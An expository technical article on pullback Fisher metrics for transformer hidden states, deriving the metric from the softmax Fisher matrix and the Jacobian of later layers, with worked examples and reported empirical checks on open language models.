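# Pullback Fisher metrics on the middle layers of transformers

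## Hidden states, predictions and the distance between them

A pullback Fisher metric measures the distance between two internal states of a neural network by how much the resulting predictions differ. Two states are close if they lead to nearly the same prediction, even if their numerical values are far apart. In a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, the states are vectors partway through the computation, and the prediction is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The metric estimates how much a small change to such a vector would shift those probabilities. Researchers use it to choose edits to a model's internal state (steering), find which inputs or components a prediction depends on (attribution), and decide what to remove when compressing a model.

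### From a middle layer to a prediction

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of size $V$, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one for each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so at any depth the vector at a position equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The hidden state $h$ is the value of the residual stream at one position, at the layer under study. It has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is small enough for exact calculation, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

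The layers after a given middle layer, together with the final normalisation step, define a function $f$ that maps the hidden state $h$ at that layer to the final representation $\lambda = f(h)$, which the model uses to compute its prediction. Both $h$ and $\lambda$ are vectors of $d$ numbers. The later layers mix information between positions, so $f$ depends on the rest of the text, but for a fixed text and trained model, $\lambda$ depends only on $h$.

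The last step is simpler. The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the product of that row with $\lambda$ is the token's score, or logit: $z = W\lambda$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves $p$ as it was.

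To compare the prediction $p$ before a change with the prediction $p'$ after it, the literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

The KL divergence from the old prediction $p$ to the new prediction $p'$ is the average, over tokens drawn from $p$, of the log of the ratio of the old probability to the new one. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical. It isn't a distance in the strict sense, because swapping $p$ and $p'$ generally gives a different value, but for very small changes the two values agree to second order in the size of the change.

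### Why Euclidean length is a poor yardstick

The Euclidean length of a change $\delta h$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, doesn't determine how much the change affects the prediction. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the hidden state has two entries, with no layers left to run, so that $h = \lambda$. Let the unembedding rows be $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and start from $\lambda = (0, 0)$, where each token has probability one half. Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate makes the logits 0.2 and 0, which raises the first token's probability to about 55 per cent and gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate is a change of the same length, but it raises both logits by 0.1 and leaves the prediction unchanged.

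Real models show the same thing on a much larger scale. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) used their version of the metric to split the hidden space at each layer of several language models into its most sensitive directions and the rest. They changed the hidden states by random steps of equal length within each part, ran the remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. At almost every layer, steps in the sensitive directions produced divergences orders of magnitude larger, and the gap typically widened towards the last layers. The researchers chose the two groups for contrast, so two steps drawn at random from the whole space should differ by much less. But the experiment does test the metric's ranking, because the divergences came from running the model. *Latent Semantic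 Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that representations far apart in Euclidean distance may produce similar token distributions.

A second problem is that Euclidean distances between hidden states depend on a choice of coordinates that the model's behaviour does not determine. Suppose an engineer multiplies the first entry of every hidden state by ten and divides it by ten again immediately afterwards. The model's predictions stay the same on every text, but a change of length 1 along that entry now has length 10 when measured between the two steps. More generally, the engineer can store $Ah$ in place of $h$ for any invertible matrix $A$, then apply $A^{-1}$ before the next layer, without changing any prediction. Picozzi (2026) begins his case against Euclidean distances between activations with this problem in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned,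 and controllable*.

An actual transformer has less of this freedom than the argument might suggest. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, by rotating all the matrices that interact with it, without changing what the model does. *SliceGPT* (2024), a compression method, relies on this invariance. It uses the fact that rotations commute with RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models with LayerNorm must be rewritten in RMSNorm form before the invariance holds. Rotations, however, don't change Euclidean lengths. Stretching some directions more than others changes relative lengths, but this doesn't commute with the normalisation, so the stretched model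 needs the extra matrix $A^{-1}$ and no longer has the standard architecture.

The coordinate argument shows that behaviour alone cannot determine Euclidean length, but the lengths in a trained model may still be meaningful, and Picozzi's own data suggest they are. He computed the distances between the same set of contexts in ten independently trained models, once from middle-layer activations and once from next-token distributions. He then measured how well the models agreed on which contexts are close together. The mean rank correlation was 0.62 for the activations and 0.88 for the predictions. The models' activation distances evidently have something in common, though less than their prediction distances do.

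### Jacobians, quadratic forms and pullbacks

The Jacobian $J$ of the later layers is the $d \times d$ matrix of first derivatives of the final representation $\lambda$ with respect to the hidden state $h$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th coordinate of $\lambda$ changes with the $j$-th coordinate of $h$. A small change $\delta h$ in the hidden state changes the final representation by approximately $J\,\delta h$. Because $f$ is not linear, $J$ differs from one hidden state to another.

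A quadratic form is a rule that uses a symmetric matrix $M$ to assign a single number to a vector $v$:

$$v^\top M v = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, v_i v_j$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, the quadratic form $v^\top M v$ is the squared Euclidean length of the step $v$. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the form equals 100 for a unit step along the first axis and 1 for a unit step along the second, and the steps with any given positive value form an ellipse. A Riemannian metric assigns such a quadratic form to every point of a space to measure small steps from that point, and the form varies smoothly from point to point.

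Sometimes a good metric exists on the output side of a function and none on the input side. Pulling the metric back means measuring an input step by the output step it causes. Latitude and longitude are a familiar case. A degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres of ground at the equator and about half that at 60 degrees north, so the numbers on the map are a bad guide to distance. Pulling ground distance back to the map gives a rule, different at each latitude, for turning small steps in degrees into kilometres. In symbols, if $M$ measures steps in $\lambda$, then a step $\delta h$ costs

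$$(J\,\delta h)^\top M\,(J\,\delta h) = \delta h^\top (J^\top M J)\,\delta h$$

and the matrix $J^\top M J$ is the pullback of $M$.

The pullback metric solves the coordinate problem. Multiplying the first entry of $h$ by ten makes a step along it ten times longer and the matching column of the Jacobian ten times smaller, so the step's length under the metric doesn't change. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) gives the same transformation rule for changing the coordinates of a model's parameters.

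What remains is to choose the metric on the output side. For a softmax prediction it is the output Fisher matrix,

$$H = W^\top F W, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top,$$

which is the covariance of the unembedding rows when one draws tokens from the current prediction. Half of $\delta\lambda^\top H\,\delta\lambda$ approximates the KL divergence that a small change $\delta\lambda$ causes. In the two-token example $H$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and half of $0.1^2$ is the 0.005 nats found above. Pulling $H$ back through the later layers gives the pullback Fisher metric, $G = J^\top H J$.

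| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | $d$ | hidden state at the layer under study |
| $\lambda$ | $d$ | final representation, after the last layer and normalisation |
| $W$ | $V \times d$ | unembedding matrix |
| $p$ | $V$ | predicted distribution over tokens |
| $F$ | $V \times V$ | logit Fisher matrix |
| $H$ | $d \times d$ | output Fisher matrix |
| $J$ | $d \times d$ | Jacobian of $\lambda$ with respect to $h$ |
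| $G$ | $d \times d$ | pullback Fisher metric |

Notation varies between papers. For instance, Mudarisov and colleagues write $K$ for the metric and differentiate all the way to the logits, so their Jacobian includes $W$.

Picozzi justifies the choice of Fisher information with Chentsov's theorem, by which it gives the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that is invariant under transformations preserving statistical information. Researchers must still choose which distribution to apply it to. Work on $G$ nearly always uses the next-token distribution, although a hidden state may also hold information that matters only for later tokens.

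### Where the idea came from

Fisher information began in statistics as a measure of how well data can distinguish nearby values of a parameter. C. R. Rao's 1945 paper on the accuracy of parameter estimates used it to define a metric on families of distributions, now called the Fisher–Rao metric. Shun-ichi Amari brought the metric to neural networks. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), he used it to adjust training steps so that their size reflects the change in the model's distribution rather than in its raw parameters.

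The move from parameters to internal states came with generative models. A variational autoencoder learns a short code for each piece of data and a decoder that turns a code into a distribution over possible data. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2021) notes that a smooth transformation of the codes, undone in the decoder, can fit the data equally well, so the space of codes should not be treated as Euclidean. Earlier work had pulled back the Euclidean metric of the data space, which suited decoders with Gaussian outputs but did not extend to discrete data. The paper instead pulls back the Fisher–Rao metric of the decoder's distributions, which works for almost any type of output.

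One of their worked cases is a decoder that outputs a probability for each of several categories. A language model's softmax does the same with a very large number of categories, so the construction carries over with little change. However, their proofs assume that every small step in the code has some first-order effect on the output distribution, and this is not guaranteed for a transformer's hidden state. $G$ can therefore be zero along some directions. It is then strictly a degenerate metric, though most authors still call it a metric.

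Work on language models first applied the pullback at the output end of the network. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, pulled the Fisher–Rao metric back to the final hidden state to measure predictive sensitivity, and described the pullback as a well-established tool. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, also worked with vectors that feed directly into a softmax, and argued that the distance between two such vectors should reflect the distance between the distributions they produce. Other papers apply the pullback at the input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) pulls the metric back to the embeddings of input tokens, for attribution. *GIF* (2026) pulls it back to a span of the input to control how information flows from there to the output, and includes a machine-checked proof of the local link between the metric and KL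 divergence.

Researchers turned to the middle layers in the same year, largely because people who steer models usually intervene there. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed $G$ exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small and measured how close it was to a multiple of the identity matrix, which it would be if small steps of equal length changed the predictions equally in every direction. At every layer, even the best-fitting multiple differed from $G$ by more than 97 per cent in relative Frobenius norm (the root of the summed squared entries). Mudarisov and colleagues also arrived at $G$, by asking which hidden states are compatible with a low prediction error.

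Picozzi tested the metric's accuracy most directly. He made small changes to activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of 11 models, and compared the metric's predicted KL divergence with the measured value. Over 99 cases, the median ratio of measured to predicted was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. He deliberately kept the changes local, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

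## How the metric is built from the output Fisher matrix and the Jacobian

The formula $G = J^\top H J$ comes from expanding the KL divergence to second order in a small change to the hidden state. The softmax alone determines $H$, and the later layers enter only through their first derivatives, $J$. Wang and colleagues prove the formula by writing the KL divergence in terms of a single convex function, the log-partition function, which shortens most of the algebra.

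### From the softmax to the output Fisher matrix

The log-partition function is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax:

$$\psi(\lambda) = \log \sum_j e^{w_j^\top \lambda}, \qquad \log p_i(\lambda) = w_i^\top \lambda - \psi(\lambda)$$

Its gradient is the average unembedding row under the current prediction, $\nabla\psi(\lambda) = \sum_i p_i w_i = \bar w$. To get the second derivatives, differentiate once more, using $\nabla p_i = p_i (w_i - \bar w)$:

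$$\nabla^2 \psi(\lambda) = \sum_i p_i (w_i - \bar w)(w_i - \bar w)^\top = W^\top F W = H$$

So the output Fisher matrix is the Hessian of $\psi$. Because it is also a covariance matrix, it has no negative eigenvalues, so $\psi$ is convex and its graph never lies below any of its tangent planes.

Now move the final representation from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + \delta\lambda$. The log of the ratio of old to new probability for token $i$ is $\psi(\lambda + \delta\lambda) - \psi(\lambda) - w_i^\top \delta\lambda$. The KL divergence is the average of this over tokens drawn from the old prediction. Averaging turns $w_i$ into $\bar w$, which is the gradient of $\psi$:

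$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\lambda \,\|\, p_{\lambda+\delta\lambda}) = \psi(\lambda + \delta\lambda) - \psi(\lambda) - \nabla\psi(\lambda)^\top \delta\lambda$$

This formula is exact for steps of any size. The right-hand side is the height of $\psi$ above its tangent plane at $\lambda$, called the Bregman divergence of $\psi$. The formula subtracts the constant and first-order terms of the Taylor expansion of $\psi(\lambda + \delta\lambda)$, leaving $\tfrac12\,\delta\lambda^\top H\,\delta\lambda$ plus a remainder of third order in the step.

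Mudarisov and colleagues also give the KL divergence as an integral. Let $\Delta z = W\delta\lambda$ be the change in the logits and $F_t$ the logit Fisher matrix at a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line from the old logits to the new ones. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta z^\top F_t\,\Delta z\;dt$$

The weights $1-t$ integrate to one half, so holding $F_t$ at its starting value recovers the quadratic formula. Treating $F$ as constant over the step is therefore the only approximation at the output end of the network.

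$F$ depends heavily on how confident the model is. Its largest eigenvalue is at most one half, which it reaches when two tokens share all the probability equally. Zhang uses this to show that the KL divergence of any step is at most $\frac{1}{4}\sigma_{\max}(W)^2\|\delta\lambda\|^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$. There is no matching lower bound. When one token has probability 0.99, its diagonal entry $p(1-p)$ in $F$ is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at probability one half. A given change in the logits therefore produces a much smaller KL divergence when the model is nearly certain.

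### Bringing in the later layers

A step $\delta h$ at the middle layer changes the final representation by $J\,\delta h$ plus an error $e$ of second order in the step, because the later layers aren't linear. Put both into the quadratic term:

$$\tfrac12 (J\delta h + e)^\top H (J\delta h + e) = \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top J^\top H J\,\delta h + (J\delta h)^\top H e + \tfrac12\, e^\top H e$$

The middle term on the right multiplies a first-order quantity by a second-order one, so it is of third order. The last term is of fourth order. The curvature of the later layers thus has no effect on the KL divergence at second order, and

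$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta h}) = \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h + O(\|\delta h\|^3), \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

For a step in the direction $v$, the vector $WJv$ gives the rate at which each token's logit changes, and the quadratic form $v^\top G v$ is the variance of those rates over tokens drawn from the current prediction. This variance is large if the step raises the logits of some likely tokens relative to other likely tokens. It is small if the logits of all the likely tokens change at about the same rate, even if the logits of tokens with negligible probability change differently. Because a variance can't be negative, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

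### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with unembedding rows $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and start from $\lambda = (0,0)$. All three logits are zero and each token has probability one third. The average row is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the covariance of the rows is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2/9 & -1/9 \\ -1/9 & 2/9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the later layers multiply the first coordinate of the hidden state by 3 and the second by 0.1, so that $J = \mathrm{diag}(3,\,0.1)$. Then

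$$G = J^\top H J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1/30 \\ -1/30 & 1/450 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a step of 0.1 along the first axis, the metric gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.0100$ nats. The step takes $\lambda$ to $(0.3,\,0)$, where the tangent-plane formula gives the exact value, $\log\frac{e^{0.3}+2}{3} - 0.1 = 0.0103$ nats. For the same step along the second axis, the metric gives a divergence 900 times smaller. $H$ has the same diagonal entry for both axes, so the difference comes from the Jacobian, which stretches the first axis 30 times as much as the second and appears twice in the formula.

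| Step from $h$ | Metric | KL, old to new | KL, new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 along the first axis | 0.00250 | 0.00254 | 0.00258 |
| 0.1 along the first axis | 0.01000 | 0.01031 | 0.01058 |
| 0.1 along the second axis | 0.0000111 | 0.0000111 | 0.0000111 |

The later layers are exactly linear in this example, so the 3 per cent error in the second row comes entirely from the change in $H$ during the step. As the first token's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.403, the top left entry of $H$ rises from 0.222 to 0.241.

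The last column of the table gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new prediction to the old one. Swapping the two predictions moves the tangent plane to the new point, so the leading term uses $H$ at $\lambda + \delta\lambda$ instead of at $\lambda$. These two matrices differ by an amount proportional to the step. The leading term multiplies that difference by the step twice, which makes it third order, so both directions have the same quadratic form. In the table, halving the step along the first axis shrinks the gap between the two directions from about 0.00028 to 0.00004 nats, roughly a seventh, whereas a purely cubic gap would shrink to an eighth.

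Zhang proves the result for the new-to-old direction and for the symmetric version of the KL divergence. He also extends it to the $f$-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ that includes the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance. For any sufficiently smooth $f$-divergence, the leading term is the same quadratic form times a constant, so small steps rank in the same order whichever of these measures researchers use. His proofs concern the final hidden state, but pulling the result back through $J$ to an earlier layer adds only third-order terms, for the reason given above.

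### Exact for the KL divergence, approximate for a loss on real text

$G$ often appears in discussions of second-order training methods, where people describe it as an approximation to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For the KL divergence from the model's own prediction it is not an approximation at all. Both statements follow from the chain rule. If $L$ is any smooth function of the final representation, its Hessian with respect to the hidden state is

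$$\nabla_h^2 L = J^\top (\nabla_\lambda^2 L)\, J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda_k}\, \nabla_h^2 \lambda_k$$

The first term contains the curvature of $L$, and the second contains the curvature of the network, weighted by the gradient of $L$ at the output. Dropping the second term gives the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix.

Let $L$ be the KL divergence from the unperturbed prediction to the perturbed one. At zero perturbation, $L$ is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero in every direction. The second term therefore vanishes however strongly the network curves, and $G$ is the exact Hessian. *Jacobian Scopes* makes this argument for changes to the embeddings of input tokens, but it works at any layer because it requires only that $\lambda$ be a smooth function of the perturbed vector. $G$ gives the exact second derivatives only at zero perturbation, so the divergence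 for a finite step still differs from the quadratic prediction, as 0.0103 differs from 0.0100 above.

Training uses a different function, the negative log-probability of the token $y$ that actually comes next. In terms of the log-partition function this loss is

$$L_y = \psi(\lambda) - w_y^\top \lambda$$

The label appears only in the linear part of the loss, so the curvature with respect to $\lambda$ is $H$ whichever token is correct. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that $G$ is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix for every label. But the slope with respect to $\lambda$ is now $\bar w - w_y$, which is generally not zero, so the Hessian still includes a term from the curvature of the network.

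This can reverse the sign of the second derivative. If the later layers in the three-token example make the first coordinate nonlinear, with $\lambda_1 = 3h_1 + 3h_1^2$, the Jacobian at $h = 0$ is unchanged, and so is $G$, whose top left entry is 2. The second derivative of $\lambda_1$ is 6. If the first token is correct, the slope of the loss along $\lambda_1$ is $\tfrac13 - 1 = -\tfrac23$, so the network's curvature contributes $-4$ and the true second derivative of the loss is $-2$. If either of the other tokens is correct, the slope is $\tfrac13$, the contribution is $+2$, and the second derivative is 4, twice the entry in $G$.

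The three tokens are equally likely under the model, so the average of $-2$, 4 and 4 is 2. This matches the entry in $G$ because the KL divergence is the average increase in $L_y$ for labels $y$ drawn from the model's own prediction. Averaging over those labels cancels the slopes, and with them the network's curvature.

Mudarisov and colleagues bound the part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out. Their loss is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $q$ is a target distribution, and its value at the hidden state in question is $\varepsilon$. If $q$ puts all its probability on the correct token, this is the usual training loss. The omitted part, or residual, is

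$$R = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\nabla_h^2 z_i, \qquad \|R\| \le M\,\|p - q\|_2 \le M\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where $\|R\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $R$. The number $M$ limits how strongly the logits curve near $h$. To compute it exactly, one would take the largest absolute eigenvalue of each logit's second-derivative matrix, square these, sum over the vocabulary and take the square root, then find the largest such value in the neighbourhood. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second combines $\|p-q\|_2 \le \|p-q\|_1$ with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. If the target is the model's own prediction, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the residual disappears, in agreement with the argument from the chain rule.

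The bound is loose at the losses language models commonly have on ordinary text. Two distributions are at most $\sqrt2$ apart in Euclidean distance, and $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ reaches that value at a loss of 1 nat, when the correct token has a probability of about 37 per cent. At higher losses, $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ exceeds this maximum and no longer tightens the bound. The theorem also assumes that a finite $M$ exists but doesn't give its value. This assumption is reasonable locally for a transformer with smooth activation functions, as long as the denominators in its normalisation steps stay away from zero.

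Mudarisov and colleagues infer from the theorem that $G$ is the dominant part of the curvature when the loss is low. This follows if the target spreads its probability over several tokens, because the residual goes to zero as the prediction approaches the target, but $F$ does not. The inference is less secure for a single correct token, because $F$ goes to zero as well. If two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and the first is correct, $\|p-q\|_2$ is 0.014 and the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is 0.020. At 0.999 and 0.001, the values are 0.0014 and 0.0020. Both fall tenfold, so the bound on the residual shrinks no faster than $F$. The residual may well be small compared with $G$ in practice, but a low loss doesn't guarantee this, because it also depends on how strongly the network curves.

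### The same matrix from gradients of log-probabilities

There is another way to write $G$, closer to how statisticians define Fisher information. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of $\log p(y)$ with respect to the hidden state. Statisticians call this gradient the score. For a softmax output it is

$$g_y = J^\top (w_y - \bar w)$$

If one draws $y$ from the model's prediction, the average of $g_y$ is zero. The average of its outer product with itself is

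$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[g_y g_y^\top\right] = J^\top \Big(\sum_y p_y (w_y - \bar w)(w_y - \bar w)^\top\Big) J = G$$

Zhang derives this form for the final hidden state. *Jacobian Scopes* defines the Fisher matrix this way, then derives the version with the softmax and the Jacobian.

In the three-token example with linear later layers, the gradients of the log-probabilities are $(2, -\tfrac1{30})$ for the first token, $(-1, \tfrac1{15})$ for the second and $(-1, -\tfrac1{30})$ for the third, which sum to zero. The squares of their first entries are 4, 1 and 1, and the average is 2, the top left entry of $G$. In general, $v^\top G v$ is the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change along $v$. The rates themselves average to zero because increases for some tokens offset decreases for others, but their squares cannot cancel.

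The tokens must be drawn from the model's predicted distribution. Using the token that actually follows in the text gives a different matrix, usually called the empirical Fisher. If that token is the first one in the example, the outer product of its gradient has 4 in the top left corner where $G$ has 2. It also gives zero length to steps perpendicular to that gradient, although such steps shift probability between the other two tokens. The outer-product form also helps with computation, because each $g_y$ takes only one backward pass through the later layers and a sample of tokens can replace the whole vocabulary.

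### What a change of coordinates preserves

A step has the same length under the pullback metric in all coordinates, so the matrix $G$ itself has to change with them. If $\tilde h = Ah$ replaces $h$, for an invertible matrix $A$, the Jacobian becomes $JA^{-1}$ and the metric becomes

$$\tilde G = A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of $A^{-1}$. A step $\delta h$ becomes $A\,\delta h$, so the factors of $A$ cancel in the quadratic form. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions with a nonzero cost, also stays the same.

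The eigenvalues are another matter. In the example, the larger eigenvalue of $G$ is about 1,200 times the smaller. Measure the second coordinate in units 30 times as large, so that $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, \tfrac1{30})$, and the metric becomes

$$\tilde G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The model's predictions haven't changed, but a matrix that looked almost flat in one direction now looks fairly round. Eigenvectors compare steps of equal Euclidean length, and the new coordinates assign different lengths to the same steps.

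The spectrum of $G$ therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, although rotating the residual stream doesn't change the eigenvalues. Zhang recommends that researchers whiten the hidden states (rescale them so that they vary equally in all directions over a dataset) before comparing spectra between layers or training checkpoints. He also suggests reporting ratios of eigenvalues, which stay the same under a uniform rescaling. But the example shows that these ratios can change when coordinates are stretched by different amounts.

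Gradients and steps transform differently under the same change of coordinates. If $q$ is the gradient of some score with respect to $h$, it becomes $A^{-\top}q$ in the new coordinates, whereas a step $\delta h$ becomes $A\,\delta h$. The effect on the model of adding $q$ to the hidden state therefore depends on the coordinates. When $G$ is invertible, $G^{-1}q$ transforms as a step does. Wang and colleagues base their steering method on this distinction, using the pullback metric to convert the gradient of a concept score into a step direction.

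### Checking the quadratic form on real models

Mudarisov and colleagues tested the expansion before using it. They used ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 Mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, layer and target position, they ran the model normally and recorded the hidden state. They then added random perturbations of several sizes to that state, ran the remaining layers and compared the measured change in the output with predictions made from the original state.

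They did this for two losses. The first was cross-entropy on the actual next token, for which they compared three predictors: the linear term from the gradient, the quadratic term $\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h$, and the sum of the two. The second was the KL divergence from the model's own unperturbed prediction, which they call teacher-KL, and for this they used only the quadratic term. They judged the predictors mainly by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measured changes that a predictor accounts for. They averaged within each model first and then across models, so that each model had equal weight.

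For cross-entropy, the linear predictor and the sum gave almost identical results, and the quadratic term alone did much worse. The three-token example, again with linear later layers, shows why. If the first token is correct, then for a step of 0.1 along the first axis the linear term is $-0.2$, the quadratic term is $+0.01$, and the exact change in loss is $-0.190$. The linear term is 20 times as large as the quadratic term at this step size, and would be 200 times as large for a step of 0.01. If either of the other tokens is correct, the linear term is $+0.1$, so the linear terms cancel when averaged over the three equally likely tokens, and only the quadratic term remains at leading order.

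For the KL divergence, the quadratic term became strongly predictive at moderate perturbation sizes. It did less well at the smallest ones, even though the approximation should improve as steps shrink. The paper attributes this to very small steps causing changes too close to numerical noise to measure. That is plausible because the models typically ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Steps in random directions also tend to change the output little. *Jacobian Scopes* calculates for its own pullback that a random step of small length $r$ in $d$ dimensions produces a KL divergence of about $r^2/(2d)$ times the sum of the eigenvalues, on average. When $d$ is in the thousands, a few large eigenvalues therefore contribute little to the divergence from a typical step.

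In a second check, Mudarisov and colleagues used text from WikiText and FineWeb and perturbed the hidden states along the directions with the largest eigenvalues, where even a short step has a clear effect. The rank correlation between predicted and measured KL divergence was highest for the smallest steps and generally fell as the steps grew, as expected from a local approximation.

Neither check strictly tests the formula's scale. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a prediction that was always too large by a factor of two would score perfectly. $R^2$ penalises such errors, but the researchers limited it to between $-1$ and 1 before averaging, because it can become very negative when the measured changes barely vary. This keeps a few degenerate cases from dominating the curves but also hides how bad the worst fits were. Picozzi's measured-to-predicted ratios,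 which were close to one, are better evidence that the factor of one half and the size of $G$ are right, though they come from smaller models.

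## What the later layers contribute, within and across token positions

The Jacobian $J$ of the later layers is the product of one Jacobian per layer. At a single token position, one can multiply these one at a time, starting from the output. For predictions at later positions, the calculation must also account for attention, which carries a change at one position to many others.

### One layer at a time

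Layer $\ell$ adds a correction $b_\ell$ to the hidden state, so its own Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of that correction:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad A_\ell = I + B_\ell$$

The identity comes from the skip connection, which carries the old state past the layer unchanged. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the output is the Jacobian from layer $\ell+1$ multiplied by $A_\ell$. From this Wang and colleagues derive a recursion for the metric:

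$$G^{(\ell)} = A_\ell^\top\, G^{(\ell+1)} A_\ell$$

The length of a step before the layer equals the length, under the next layer's metric, of the step it causes after the layer. If $B_\ell$ is small, the two metrics are nearly the same. The recursion starts at the final normalisation, which has no skip connection. If $N$ is its Jacobian, the metric just after the last layer is $N^\top H N$.

The recursion limits how uneven the metric can become. The condition number of $G$, written $\mathrm{cond}(G)$, is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. For $A_\ell$ it is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which are the most and the least that $A_\ell$ can stretch a unit vector. Stretching a step by some factor multiplies its cost by the square of that factor, so for invertible $A_\ell$

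$$\mathrm{cond}(G^{(\ell)}) \le \mathrm{cond}(A_\ell)^2\; \mathrm{cond}(G^{(\ell+1)})$$

If $B_\ell$ maps every unit vector to a vector of length at most $\rho < 1$, then $\mathrm{cond}(A_\ell)$ is at most $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, one layer can multiply the condition number of the metric by at most 1.49, and twenty layers by at most about 3,000.

This is only an upper bound, because one layer can undo the distortion of another. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate by 1.5 and the next stretches the second coordinate by 1.5. Together they stretch everything equally and leave the condition number unchanged, although the bound allows it to grow fivefold. The condition number reaches the bound only if every layer stretches the directions to which the next metric is most sensitive and shrinks those to which it is least sensitive.

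Wang and colleagues measured condition numbers at several depths. The table gives the median over contexts.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | $9.5 \times 10^7$ (layer 3) | $7.1 \times 10^7$ (layer 6) | $4.9 \times 10^7$ (layer 11) |
| Llama-3-8B | $1.2 \times 10^4$ (layer 8) | $4.0 \times 10^3$ (layer 16) | $3.9 \times 10^3$ (layer 24) |
| Qwen3-8B | $1.2 \times 10^5$ (layer 6) | $1.8 \times 10^4$ (layer 18) | $2.9 \times 10^3$ (layer 27) |

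The metric becomes more uneven towards the early layers, but slowly. In GPT-2 Small the condition number roughly doubles over eight layers, an average of 8 or 9 per cent per layer. In Qwen3-8B it grows about fortyfold over 21 layers, or 19 per cent per layer.

The rows aren't comparable. The values for the two larger models cover only the 50 directions that an approximation retained, so they leave out the smallest eigenvalues. The GPT-2 values cover the whole spectrum, but 32-bit arithmetic can't reliably resolve ratios near $10^8$. If the computation used that precision, rounding error may account for part of the smallest eigenvalues.

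### The derivative of a normalisation step

In most current models, each attention or feed-forward step first normalises the hidden state. RMSNorm divides the state $x$ by its root-mean-square size $r$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma_i$. Let $\hat x$ be the unit vector in the direction of $x$. Ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$n(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial n}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,(I - \hat x \hat x^\top)$$

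The factor $I - \hat x \hat x^\top$ removes the part of a step that points along $x$, because making the state 1 per cent longer also makes $r$ 1 per cent larger and leaves the output unchanged. The factor $1/r$ scales the rest of the step, so a step of fixed length has a tenth of the effect on the normalised vector if the hidden state is ten times as large.

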